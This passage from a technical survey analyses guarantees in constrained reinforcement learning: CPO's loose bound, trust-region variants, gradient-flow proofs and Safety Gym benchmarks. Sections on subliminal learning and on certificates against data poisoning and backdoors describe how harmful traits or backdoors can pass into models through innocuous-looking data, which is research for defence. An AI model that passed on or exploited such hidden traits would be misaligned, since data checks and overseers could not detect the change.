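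TRPO also limits the average divergence over visited states instead of the maximum, because a limit at every state is too hard to compute. Methods for training language models still make this substitution. For example, *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states the bound using the maximum divergence and then constrains an average over the batch.

### The violation that CPO's theorem permits

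Achiam and colleagues applied the bound to cost as well as reward. They first describe an update that adds the full penalty to the predicted cost and requires the sum to stay below d. With exact averages, every policy that this update produces meets the limit. Its steps are again very small when γ is close to 1, so their algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), replaces the penalty with a trust region. It chooses the policy with the best predicted reward among those with a predicted cost of at most d and an average KL divergence of at most δ. Their Proposition 2 bounds the true cost of the result:

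J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. Each update starts from a fresh measurement of the current cost, so the bound does not build up over training. This is a strength compared with the bounds on gradient flow that compound from step to step.

The bound can be too loose to be useful. For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it permits a violation of 0.1414 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the total cannot exceed 100, so the bound excludes nothing. Reducing the permitted violation to 1 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is about two million times smaller.

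The experiments in the CPO paper used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01. With ε = 1, the bound for these settings allows a violation of about 5,630, although the total cost can be at most 200. Reducing the allowed violation to 1 would require a δ of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the task where a simulated humanoid runs in a circle, the limit was 10. The bound would rule out some outcomes there only if ε were below about 0.034, which the algorithm does not enforce. An ε that small means that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost by less than about 0.034 in every state, however rare.

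Part of the excess comes from the bound on the difference between state distributions. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 this bound is 14, but the largest possible difference by the same measure is 2. Replacing 14 with 2 would reduce the permitted violation from 1,400 to 200, which is still twice the largest possible total.

Replacing the largest divergence with the average also has a drawback, because the bound then shrinks more slowly as the divergence shrinks. The penalty of Schulman and colleagues shrinks in proportion to the divergence. With their ε at 1, a largest divergence of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ would reduce it to 1. The permitted violation in Proposition 2 shrinks only with the square root of δ, so a trust region a hundred times smaller makes it only ten times smaller.

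### A step that passes every check

It is easy to construct an update that meets all of CPO's conditions and breaks the safety limit by a wide margin. A vacuous bound alone does not show that such violations can happen.

A robot walks along a path beside a ledge. At each step on the path, it moves onto the ledge with probability x. Once on the ledge, it falls with probability y and otherwise returns to the path. After a fall it stays down and incurs a cost of 1 per step. Under the old policy, x and y are both 0.0001, and with γ = 0.99 the expected cost is about 0.0001, below the limit d = 1. Under the new policy, x is 0.002 and y is 1, so the robot still rarely steps onto the ledge but always falls when it does.

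| Quantity | Value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL divergence, measured as in CPO | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Predicted cost of the new policy | 0.98 | 1 |
| True cost of the new policy | 16.4 | 1 |

The old policy is on the ledge about once in 10,000 steps, so the ledge has almost no weight in the average divergence or the predicted cost. While walking, the new policy is on the ledge about twenty times as often, and it also behaves differently there. The damage comes from these two changes combined, but a first-order prediction counts each one separately. A limit on the largest divergence in any state would have stopped the update, because the divergence on the ledge is 9.2.

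Proposition 2 holds in this example, but its bound is too loose to be useful. The expected cost when a fall is certain is about 99, so ε is about 99 and the permitted violation is about 139,000. The earlier calculations set ε to 1, which made the bound much tighter.

Sampling makes the problem worse. Several of the CPO experiments used batches of 50,000 steps. A batch of that size from the old policy would contain about five visits to the ledge and, with a probability of 99.95%, no falls. The program estimates the predicted cost by reweighting the actions in the batch, so if the batch contains no falls, the estimate is zero whatever the weights, instead of 0.98.

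### The update that runs

Even the trust-region problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network with thousands of weights. CPO solves a simpler one. If Δ is the change in the weights, g the slope of the predicted reward, b the slope of the predicted cost and c the current cost minus the limit, the program looks for

the largest g·Δ subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½Δ·HΔ ≤ δ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence. The KL divergence and its slope are both zero at the current policy, so its approximation has to be quadratic. With a single cost limit this problem has an explicit solution.

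The program then runs a backtracking line search. It starts with the full step and shortens it until the predicted cost and the KL divergence, both computed without the linear and quadratic approximations, are within their limits. The table compares the algorithm as implemented with the penalized update that provably meets the cost limit.

| In the proof | In the program | Does the line search correct for it? |
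|---|---|---|
| Penalty that covers the worst case | Fixed divergence limit δ | No |
| Predicted reward and cost as curved functions of the weights | Straight lines through the current weights | Yes, for cost |
| KL divergence | Quadratic approximation | Yes |
| Exact solution for the step | Conjugate gradient, an iterative method that stops early | Partly: it can shorten a poor step but not turn it |
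| Averages over all states of the old policy | Averages over one batch | No |
| True advantages | Estimates that rely on a neural network | No |

The quadratic approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose the parameter is the driving policy's probability of braking, and an update raises it from 0.9 to 1. The quadratic formula gives 0.056, but the divergence that TRPO uses is infinite. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, their algorithm occasionally took steps large enough to ruin the policy.

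CPO's line search restores the conditions of Proposition 2, but with batch averages in place of exact ones. It cannot do more because it tests the proposed policy only on the old policy's data. In the ledge example, it would accept the full step. It also doesn't catch errors in the advantages. In the higher-dimensional tasks, Achiam and colleagues found that one setting of their estimator greatly overstated the slope of the cost, which caused the algorithm to take unsafe steps.

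If the current policy is so far over the limit that no step in the trust region appears to bring it back, CPO switches to a recovery step, which ignores reward and moves in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest, again with a line search. Proposition 2 does not cover this step because it assumes that the update problem has a solution, and here there is none. The theorem does not limit how many updates recovery may take, and the robot has already incurred the excess cost. As an extra precaution, Achiam and colleagues trained most of their policies against a stricter cost, which added a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. This addition is an engineering safety factor whose size is not derived from the bound.

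CPO's estimate also assumes discounted costs over an infinite future, while most benchmarks limit the plain sum of costs over an episode of fixed length. At γ = 0.995, a collision on the last step of a 1,000-step episode counts for 0.7% as much as one on the first. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple task in which the estimated change in cost was wrong by more than 100%. The paper's alternative method differentiates the total cost along simulated runs, and its error is the remainder in Taylor's formula. The method requires a simulator or learned model that can supply derivatives, and the guarantee requires a value for the curvature.

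### Trust regions that contain only safe policies

CPO's cost limit doesn't affect an update until the policy is close to the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, instead build the limit into the measure of distance between policies. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, adds a barrier term to the KL divergence that goes to infinity as the new policy's true cost approaches the limit. A trust region of any finite size δ around a safe policy therefore contains only safe policies, so the ideal update never violates the limit.

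Computing this distance requires the true cost of each candidate policy, but the surrogate was needed because that cost is unknown. The practical algorithm therefore uses the predicted cost in the barrier. It also uses TRPO's linear and quadratic approximations, with a line search. If the policy becomes unsafe, a recovery step runs until the cost is well below the limit (80% of it in the experiments), so that the policy doesn't stay close to the limit.

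In the ledge example, this substitution lets C-TRPO accept an update that the exact barrier would have excluded. With δ = 0.01 and a barrier weight of 1, C-TRPO would reject the earlier update, because its predicted cost of 0.98 is too close to the limit. It would accept an update with x = 0.002 and y = 0.1, because the predicted cost is only 0.10 and the KL divergence and barrier term add up to about 0.009, which is below δ. The true cost of that policy is 1.9, nearly twice the limit.

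The barrier also weakens near the limit. In their experiments, Milosevic and colleagues build it from the function z·log z, which stays finite down to z = 0. With the same settings, and counting only the barrier term, one update may use up about a fifth of a remaining margin of 0.5 but all of a margin of 0.01. The alternative they mention, −log z, does not have this weakness.

Two results still hold in weaker form. The practical update has a worst-case bound of the same type as CPO's, but the bound excludes the part of δ that the barrier uses up. The worst-case term depends on the square root of what remains, so a barrier that uses half of δ lowers the term by only about 30%. The stronger result is a theorem that the set of safe policies is forward invariant, but it applies to the continuous path that the method follows in the limit of infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the parameters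 can represent every policy, as a table of probabilities can. Milosevic and colleagues infer that the real algorithm stays safe if δ is small and the advantage estimates are accurate enough. They do not calculate how small or how accurate, so an engineer cannot use the theorem to check whether a δ of 0.01 is safe.

### Reducing cost by a fixed share

When a cost stands for an event that should never happen, the natural limit is zero, but CPO can get stuck with that limit. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives an example with two states. Action a leads from the first state to the second, where the reward is. In the second state, action a can incur a cost and action b is safe, so the best policy takes a and then b. An initial policy that mixes the actions in both states has a positive cost, so CPO starts in recovery, and the quickest way to lower the cost includes staying away from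 the second state. Even with exact calculations, CPO never raises the probability of reaching the second state above its initial value, so a policy that starts with a 10% probability of reaching it ends with at most 10% of the achievable reward.

SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share (75% in the main experiments) of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that the ideal update never increases the cost and that the cost converges to the lowest achievable value. For any share below 100%, the reward also converges to the best value possible at that cost. The theorem doesn't assume small steps, because the ideal update uses the true costs and rewards.

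The practical version computes one step for reward and one for cost, each from a linear approximation, and blends them. Only a local guarantee remains. If the slope of the cost is not zero, some short enough move along the blended step lowers the true cost, and if the reward slope does not conflict with the cost step, some short enough move does not lower the reward. Both results assume exact slopes, and the theorem gives no formula for how short the move must be. The line search checks the KL divergence and the predicted cost on the batch, but passing these checks does not establish that the move is short enough to lower the true cost.

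SB-TRPO also does not guarantee a safe policy at every stage of training. Its ideal cost only falls towards the minimum, so early policies may be dangerous. Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting, and recommend additional safeguards once the policy is in use.

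## Proofs about training that follow gradient flow

The invariance theorem for C-TRPO applies to a continuous path through the space of policies, and the practical algorithm only approximates that path. Many proofs about training similarly replace gradient descent with gradient flow, the path it would follow with infinitely small steps, because this makes the calculations much shorter.

### What the flow makes easy

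Along gradient flow on a loss f, the chain rule gives df/dt = −‖∇f‖², so the loss never increases, however strongly f curves. For gradient descent, the same conclusion needs an upper bound on the curvature and a step size below a threshold set by that bound.

Theorists use the same shortcut for other quantities. A Lyapunov function is a quantity V that falls along every path of a system, so the system can never reach a state where V is higher than at the start. If the system moves with velocity v(x), the proof only has to check the sign of ∇V·v. A finite step of size η changes V by

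V(x + ηv) − V(x) = η∇V·v + ½η²·v·(∇²V)v,

where ∇²V is the matrix of second derivatives at some point along the step. If the first term is clearly negative, a small enough η keeps the sum negative. If the first term is zero, the second one decides the outcome at every step size. This happens when the flow conserves V, and also when a path runs along the edge of a safe set.

Gradient flow on the loss ½(1 − θ₁θ₂)², from the paper by Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, keeps D = θ₁² − θ₂² constant. The sharpness at a minimum is √(D² + 4), so the starting point fixes the sharpness of the minimum that the flow reaches. From (3, 0), D is 9 and the final sharpness is about 9.2. Gradient descent instead multiplies D by 1 − η²(1 − θ₁θ₂)² at each step. With step size η = 0.3 and the same start, the loss climbs from 0.5 to about 3.4 in two steps and then falls to zero at a different minimum, with a sharpness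 of about 2.6. Both methods minimize the loss, but a proof about which minimum the flow finds would be wrong for this gradient descent run.

### A game that diverges at every step size

Some training methods set two learners against each other, for example a policy that seeks reward and a multiplier that penalizes unsafe behaviour. The simplest model is a game in which one player chooses x to minimize the product xy and the other chooses y to maximize it. The equilibrium is (0, 0). The players' gradient flow is

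dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x,

and the squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0. The flow circles at a constant radius, so every disc around the origin is forward invariant.

If both players take gradient steps at the same time, then new x = x − ηy and new y = y + ηx. Squaring and adding gives

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The cross terms cancel, as in the flow, but the second-order term remains. At η = 0.1 the squared radius grows by 1% per step, and after 1,000 steps the radius is about 145 times as large. A run that starts at radius 1 leaves the disc of radius 2 at the 140th step. Smaller steps slow the spiral, as the table shows for runs of equal total time.

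| Step size η | Steps | Growth of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 145-fold |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 12-fold |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.65-fold |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 1.05-fold |

In this example, no positive step size makes the disc invariant or keeps the radius bounded, whereas any sufficiently small step size works when minimizing a single loss.

Other games behave well at small steps and become chaotic at large ones. Suppose that two identical firms sell the same product and the price falls as their total output rises. Each firm changes its output in proportion to its current output and to the extra profit from producing slightly more. If both start at the same output x, then in suitable units the flow is dx/dt = x(1 − x), which converges to the equilibrium x = 1 from every positive start. Finite steps give

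new x = x + ηx(1 − x),

which is the logistic map, the textbook example of chaos, in different units. Output settles at 1 for η below 2, alternates between two values for η slightly above 2, and first becomes chaotic at about 2.57. At η = 3, a difference of one millionth between two starting points typically grows to the size of the output itself in about twenty steps. Even then output stays between 0 and 4/3, so a safety limit of 1.5 on output would hold although the proof of convergence no longer applies.

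### Correcting the flow, or doing without it

Backward error analysis, a technique from numerical mathematics, looks for a different flow that finite steps follow more closely. For a system with velocity v and derivative matrix Dv, one Euler step agrees up to terms of order η³ with a flow whose velocity is

v − (η/2)(Dv)v.

The added term cancels the bend that a flow with velocity v would make during the step. For gradient descent, v = −∇f, and the corrected velocity is the negative gradient of

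f + (η/4)‖∇f‖².

To first order in the step size η, gradient descent follows gradient flow on the loss plus a penalty on large gradients. In the xy game, the correction adds an outward velocity of η/2 times the radius. The radius stays constant under the original flow, but over the 1,000 steps at η = 0.1 it grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, under the corrected flow, close to the factor of 145 under the discrete updates.

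This accuracy does not extend to large steps. For the loss 5x², the corrected flow is dx/dt = −(10 + 50η)x. At η = 0.05, it predicts that one step multiplies x by 0.54, and the true factor is 0.5. At η = 0.21, it predicts 0.01, but the true factor is −1.1. Further corrections of the same kind cannot produce a negative factor, because a smooth flow in one dimension cannot cross its resting point. Even at small steps, a safety proof would need a bound on the terms of order η³, which involve higher derivatives of the loss.

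A proof in discrete time avoids the flow, and it may lead to a change in the algorithm. If the players of the xy game take turns, so that the second player responds to the new x, each round conserves x² + y² − ηxy exactly, which keeps the radius bounded for η below 2. At η = 0.1, the largest radius exceeds the smallest by at most about 5% over any number of rounds. The extragradient method takes a trial step, then moves from the original point using the slopes at the trial point. Each full step multiplies the squared radius by 1 − η² + η⁴, so the method converges for every η between 0 and 1.

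### Safe gradient flow

An optimizer may have to respect constraints while it is still running, for example because each set of parameters goes straight to a machine. Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, apply the safety filter from control theory to the optimizer itself. The parameters x play the role of the state, and the negative gradient plays the role of the policy's command. If the constraints are gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, the parameters move with the velocity ξ that is closest to −∇f(x) among those that satisfy

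∇gᵢ(x)·ξ ≤ −αgᵢ(x) for every i.

They prove that the feasible set, where all constraints hold, is forward invariant, so an operator who starts the process there can stop it at any time and have a feasible answer. The set also attracts nearby infeasible points, and f never rises inside it. The theorem assumes that f and the gᵢ have locally Lipschitz derivatives, and that at every feasible point some direction strictly lowers all the constraints that are exactly at their limit.

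The theorem concerns the flow only. In preliminary experiments with Euler steps, Allibhoy and Cortés found that the largest usable step shrank towards zero as α grew, and they left a formal bound to future work. For linear constraints, a bound follows in one line:

g(x + ηξ) = g(x) + η∇g(x)·ξ ≤ (1 − αη)g(x),

which is at most zero whenever η ≤ 1/α. This is the condition that kept the sampled cart behind its wall.

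Curved constraints are harder because a step along an allowed velocity can leave the feasible set. Let the feasible set be the unit disc, with g = x² + y² − 1, and let the objective favor moving straight up. At (1, 0) the filter allows the velocity (0, 1), which is tangent to the circle. A step of size η ends at (1, η), where g = η², so every positive step leaves the disc. *Invariance Preserving Discretization Methods of Dynamical Systems* (2016) proves a similar contrast for linear dynamical systems. Euler's method has a positive safe step size at each point of an invariant polyhedron, but it has none where a path runs along the surface of an ellipsoid. Backward Euler, which uses the velocity at the end of the step, does have a safe step size there, but each update requires solving an equation.

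The reinforcement-learning version repairs this with an extra term in the filter. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, require

αV(θ) + ∇V(θ)·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where θ are the policy's parameters and V is the expected cost minus its limit. If the gradient of V has Lipschitz constant L, the descent lemma gives

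V(θ + ηξ) ≤ (1 − αη)V(θ) − (η/2)(β − Lη)‖ξ‖².

Under the 2026 theorem of Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, a safe policy stays safe if the step size η is at most 1/α and at most β/L. The β term allows for the curvature that linearization leaves out. In the disc example, L is 2, so β = 1 permits steps of up to 0.5. From (1, 0), the new filter turns the velocity inwards to about (−0.21, 0.89). A step of 0.5 ends exactly on the circle, and a step of 0.6 ends outside it.

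The 2025 theorem has the same limits but allows no margin of violation. With enough trial episodes, each update meets a given safety constraint with probability at least 1 − 2δ, for a chosen δ. The guarantee also covers some unsafe starting policies, if the violation is small enough for one update to correct.

Unlike many papers with such a condition, this one gives a formula for L, so the condition can be checked against the paper's navigation task, in which a simulated robot avoids obstacles. The task uses η = 0.1, α = 9, β = 1, a discount factor of 0.98 and a horizon of 50 steps. The step size is below the first limit, 1/α, which is 0.11, but it meets the second only if L is below 10. If the bounds on the cost and on each derivative of the policy's log-probability are set to 1, the formula gives an L of at least 2,300 and a largest allowed step of about 0.0004. The formula also appears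 to omit a factor of about 32 from one term, and restoring it raises L to about 44,000.

These values are upper bounds on the true constant, which may be small enough for the step size the researchers used. But the paper reports no value of L for its tasks, so we don't know whether the theorem covers the simulations. In the best-performing version, the researchers also clipped the weights that correct for data from older policies. Clipping biases the estimates, and the theorem assumes unbiased ones. Still, the policies that started safe remained safe throughout training in both simulated tasks.

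Other work on constrained optimization includes guarantees for both continuous and discrete time. *Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP* (2025) notes that an earlier method with constant Euler steps converges for convex problems but may produce infeasible points along the way. The paper replaces it with a safeguarded method that is proven to stay feasible and lower the objective at every iteration.

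Gao and Martínez (2026), in *Accelerated Safe Gradient Flow*, add momentum to speed up convergence on badly scaled problems. They prove invariance only in continuous time. Their filter acts on the acceleration and has two gains, c₁ and c₂. For linear constraints, the one-line argument above extends to Euler steps no larger than the smaller of 1/c₁ and 1/c₂. Their proof of fast convergence needs a large c₂, which makes this limit small. In their numerical example, c₂ would have to exceed 30, which would limit the steps covered by the argument to about 0.03, but the example uses c₂ = 10. The number of updates needed to converge also depends on the step size, so the speed-up depends on a discretization that the paper does not analyse.

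### Subliminal learning

A theorem about small steps can also describe a hazard. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. For example, a language model trained to imitate number sequences written by a teacher that prefers cats may start to prefer cats too. If the trait is harmful, checking the data for harmful content may not stop the transfer.

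Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and proved a theorem about its cause. In the theorem, the teacher and the student start from the same weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small gradient step Δ = −ε∇ℓ(θ₀) on a loss ℓ that measures the trait. The student then takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs. The theorem implies that, to first order, the student's step cannot increase ℓ.

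For imitation with squared error, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the imitated outputs with respect to the weights.

1. The teacher's outputs change by about JΔ.
2. The student's step towards them is ηJᵀJΔ.
3. Since ∇ℓ = −Δ/ε, the student's trait loss changes by about −(η/ε)‖JΔ‖².

The last expression is never positive, whatever the inputs are. It is zero only if the teacher's change is invisible in the imitated outputs.

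The theorem requires steps that are "sufficiently small" and gives no number. If the outputs were exactly linear in the weights, ordinary step sizes would be small enough. In that case, if the curvature of ℓ were at most λ and the teacher's step ε were below 2/λ, the student could even train to convergence without its trait loss rising. The restrictive assumptions are therefore that the outputs stay close to linear and that the teacher has taken only one step. After many steps, the teacher's total movement need not point along −∇ℓ(θ₀).

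In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens over many steps. Their teacher learned to classify handwritten digits. The student started from the same weights and was trained only to imitate three extra outputs, which stood for no digit, on images of random noise. It reached an average digit accuracy of 55%, where chance is 10%. The imitation gradient and the digit gradient pointed in broadly the same direction on 78% of steps, although the average cosine of the angle between them was only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the shared component from each update, digit accuracy fell to 10%, but imitation continued as before. This is good evidence that the theorem's mechanism operates beyond the first step in this small network, even though training used Adam, which rescales the gradient, instead of plain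 gradient descent.

The approximation fails when the teacher moves too far from the starting point it shares with the student. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) varied the teacher's learning rate in classical and quantum networks. As the rate increased, the student's accuracy first rose, because the teacher had more to pass on, and then fell, which they attribute to the failure of the linearization.

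Even where the theorem gives the right direction, the effect can be too small to matter. In another of their experiments, a teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student imitated only the teacher's outputs for digits. In two convolutional networks, essentially none of the confusion reached the student. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) offers a related reason. In its analysis, which starts from an idealized single step, most of the shared signal is lost if the network has few extra outputs compared with the width of its last hidden layer.

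The theorem fits the evidence from language models poorly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Subliminal learning appeared reliably with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, combined with an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. It did not appear when the researchers trained all the weights. It also did not appear with plain gradient steps, the case the theorem covers, even though the training loss was similarly low.

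The language-model experiments also differ from the theorem in how they create the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which a prompt gives the teacher its trait without changing its weights. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not fully disclose its fine-tuning procedure, so outsiders cannot compare it with the theorem's conditions.

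### Certificates for very wide networks

An attacker who alters training data may change the trained network's predictions. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) cites a case in which flipping a single label cut a network's accuracy by more than 17% on a small dataset of linked documents. A poisoning certificate proves that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction. Such proofs are difficult because each possible attack leads to a different training run.

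Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, avoid simulating those runs by using the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, this kernel is the dot product of the network's gradients with respect to its weights,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

In a sufficiently wide network, the weights barely move during training, so K stays almost constant and the network behaves as if it were linear in its weights. A formula then describes the result of training, and finding the worst attack becomes a mixed-integer linear program. Gosch and colleagues use this approach to certify graph neural networks against changes to node features, including backdoors. The label-poisoning paper uses the same kernel to certify against flipped labels, and its certificates are exact for the network that the kernel describes.

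A small example shows how the approximation depends on width. Suppose a network with m hidden units and output f = (a₁b₁ + … + a_m b_m)/√m is trained by gradient flow on a single example with target y. The kernel is the average of aᵢ² + bᵢ², and it changes at the rate (4/m)·f·(y − f), so its drift is roughly inversely proportional to the width. If all weights start at ±1 with f = 0, the kernel starts at 2. Training to a target of 3 raises it to 4.69 with two hidden units, to 2.09 with a hundred, and to 2.0009 with ten thousand.

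Finite steps are a lesser problem for this approach than finite width. If the network were exactly linear in its weights and trained with squared error, gradient descent would converge to the same final predictor as gradient flow for any step size below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training data. Once the kernel changes during training, that guarantee no longer applies, however small the steps are. Applying a certificate to a particular network would require showing that the network's predictions differ from the kernel's by less than the certified margin when it is trained on the poisoned training sets as well as the clean one.

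## Simulation benchmarks of constrained reinforcement learning

At typical settings, the proven bound on CPO's violations is higher than the largest cost a policy could incur, so experiments are needed to show how closely the algorithm keeps to its cost limit. Most use simulated robots, which can crash without harming anyone and repeat a training run from many random starts.

### CPO's own tests

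Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running along a wide circle but must stay inside a region narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects green apples and must avoid red bombs. They trained a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid on Circle, and the point mass and ant on Gather as well. They compared CPO with a primal-dual method, which subtracts the cost times a multiplier from the reward. The multiplier rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. CPO computes its penalty afresh at every update instead of carrying it over from the previous one.

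CPO brought the constrained cost close to the limit in all five environments and held it there. The primal-dual method usually ended within the limit but often overshot or overcorrected on the way. In ant Circle, it roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but could greatly reduce its reward.

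In four of the five environments, the curves show the stricter cost that CPO was given as a safety factor. This cost is never lower than the true one, so a policy exactly at the limit has some true margin left. In a separate comparison on the true cost, the safety factor almost completely offset CPO's approximation errors. Without this safety factor, which the theorem does not provide, CPO came close to the limit but did not fully meet it, even in these favourable tests.

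### Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a harder and more varied set of tests from OpenAI. Its 18 environments with safety constraints combine three robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo), three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards. The layout changes in every episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorizing a route. The limit in the experiments was an average of 25 steps with unsafe interactions per 1,000-step episode.

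Ray and colleagues measured reward and cost per episode, as well as the cost rate, which is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps. They acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one. To average over environments, they scaled each score so that unconstrained PPO gets 1. The violation score counts only the excess over the limit. If unconstrained PPO averages a cost of 125 in an environment with a limit of 25, its excess is 100, and a violation score of 0.593 corresponds to a cost of about 84.

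| Algorithm | Reward | Violation at the end | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, unconstrained | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The two Lagrangian algorithms are primal-dual methods of the kind that CPO had beaten in 2017. Here they nearly met the limit, while CPO kept more than half of the excess overall. CPO's violation score was about 0.36 for Point and Car. For Doggo it was 1.065, worse than unconstrained PPO but better than the 1.513 of unconstrained TRPO. The Lagrangian algorithms' greater safety came with lower reward. With Doggo, they stayed within the limit but earned about 5% of PPO's reward or less.

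Ray and colleagues write that "approximation errors" appear to keep CPO from meeting the limit, and infer that these environments are harder than the ones in its original tests. They acknowledge that the result contradicts the 2017 paper, whose lead author, Joshua Achiam, also co-wrote this one. The lack of the learned safety factor in this version of CPO may have contributed, as may the choice of settings. The researchers tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that better settings may exist.

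TRPO-Lagrangian makes the same kinds of linear and quadratic approximations as CPO and still roughly kept to the limit, so approximation error cannot be the whole explanation. The algorithms also respond differently to a persistent error. Suppose the true cost after each update is on average 10 higher than predicted. CPO chooses an update with a predicted cost of 25, gets 35, and repeats the error at the next update. A Lagrange multiplier keeps rising while the measured cost is above 25, so it eventually cancels a constant error, whatever its cause. This difference would account for the ranking in the table, but it doesn't identify the source of CPO's error, which could be the step size, noise, or a biased estimate of future costs.

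### Newer algorithms under a cost limit

C-TRPO builds the cost limit into the trust region. Milosevic and colleagues compared it with nine other algorithms on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, with five runs of 10 million steps per task. The suite's usual cost limit is 25. They report the final cost and the cost regret, which adds up the excess over the limit at every update.

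| Task | Final cost: CPO | C-TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | Regret: CPO | C-TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 25.1 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 1,324 | 244 | 2,774 |
| Half-cheetah velocity | 23.1 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 1,142 | 105 | 2,547 |
| Humanoid velocity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 22.0 | 117 | 186 | 1,110 |
| Hopper velocity | 25.7 | 20.4 | 13.7 | 3,568 | 1,056 | 6,076 |
| Racecar circle | 23.1 | 21.7 | 20.6 | 2,247 | 1,466 | 4,890 |
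| Point goal | 28.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 | 2,532 | 2,460 | 4,095 |
| Point push | 28.9 | 27.1 | 13.7 | 2,701 | 2,626 | 2,828 |
| Car button | 33.5 | 36.8 | 24.4 | 6,067 | 6,300 | 10,343 |

CPO ended above the cost limit of 25 on five tasks (by less than 1 on two of them), C-TRPO on three and TRPO-Lagrangian on one. During training, however, TRPO-Lagrangian had the highest regret of the three on every task. This agrees with the 2017 experiments, where the multiplier method eventually met the limit but reacted late, but not with Safety Gym, where CPO also incurred more cost over the whole of training. How well CPO compares evidently depends on the tasks, the implementation and the measure.

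C-TRPO does much better than CPO on three of the four velocity tasks, which limit the robot's speed. On Point goal, Point push and Car button, their regrets differ by less than 4%. Milosevic and colleagues nevertheless class C-TRPO as probably safe at the end of training, based on an interquartile mean over all tasks and runs. This average is reasonable for reward but a poor choice for safety, because it discards the top and bottom quarters of the results and so ignores the ten least safe of the 40 runs.

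An ablation tested whether C-TRPO's improvement over CPO came from its new trust region or its more cautious recovery rule. The recovery rule made both methods safer, but C-TRPO without it still had lower regret than CPO with it.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) replaces the TRPO machinery of the earlier version with a penalty that suits larger networks. The penalty applies when an update's predicted cost increase exceeds a fixed share w of the remaining margin. With w = 0.1 and a margin of 10, an update can raise the predicted cost by 1 before the penalty applies. The rule is the discrete-time barrier condition from control theory, applied to a policy's predicted cost instead of a robot's state. Milosevic et al. report better performance and tighter enforcement of the limit than existing algorithms that learn only from the current policy's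 data. Because the method uses a penalty, it allows unsafe policies during training, so it suits training in simulation better than on a real machine.

In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) address the multiplier's late reaction. Whenever the policy exceeds the cost limit, their algorithm adds a correction based on the shortest step that would bring a linear prediction of the cost back to the limit. For a violation g and a slope of size s, that step has length g/s. They measure how many updates a policy needs to become safe again, how much reward it keeps meanwhile, and how often violations occur. They report faster recovery and higher reward within the limit than earlier primal-dual and penalty methods.

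The derivation assumes steps small enough for curvature to be negligible, but the correction is longest where the slope is smallest. If the violation is 10 and the curvature is at most 1, a slope of 10 gives a step of length 1, and curvature can add at most 0.5 to the cost. A slope of 2 gives a step of length 5, and curvature can add up to 12.5, more than the violation the step was meant to remove. CSPO turns the step into a term in the training objective rather than taking it directly, limits the term's weight, and stops an update early if the KL divergence grows too large. These precautions make such an overshoot less likely, but they are not proven to prevent it.

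### A limit of zero

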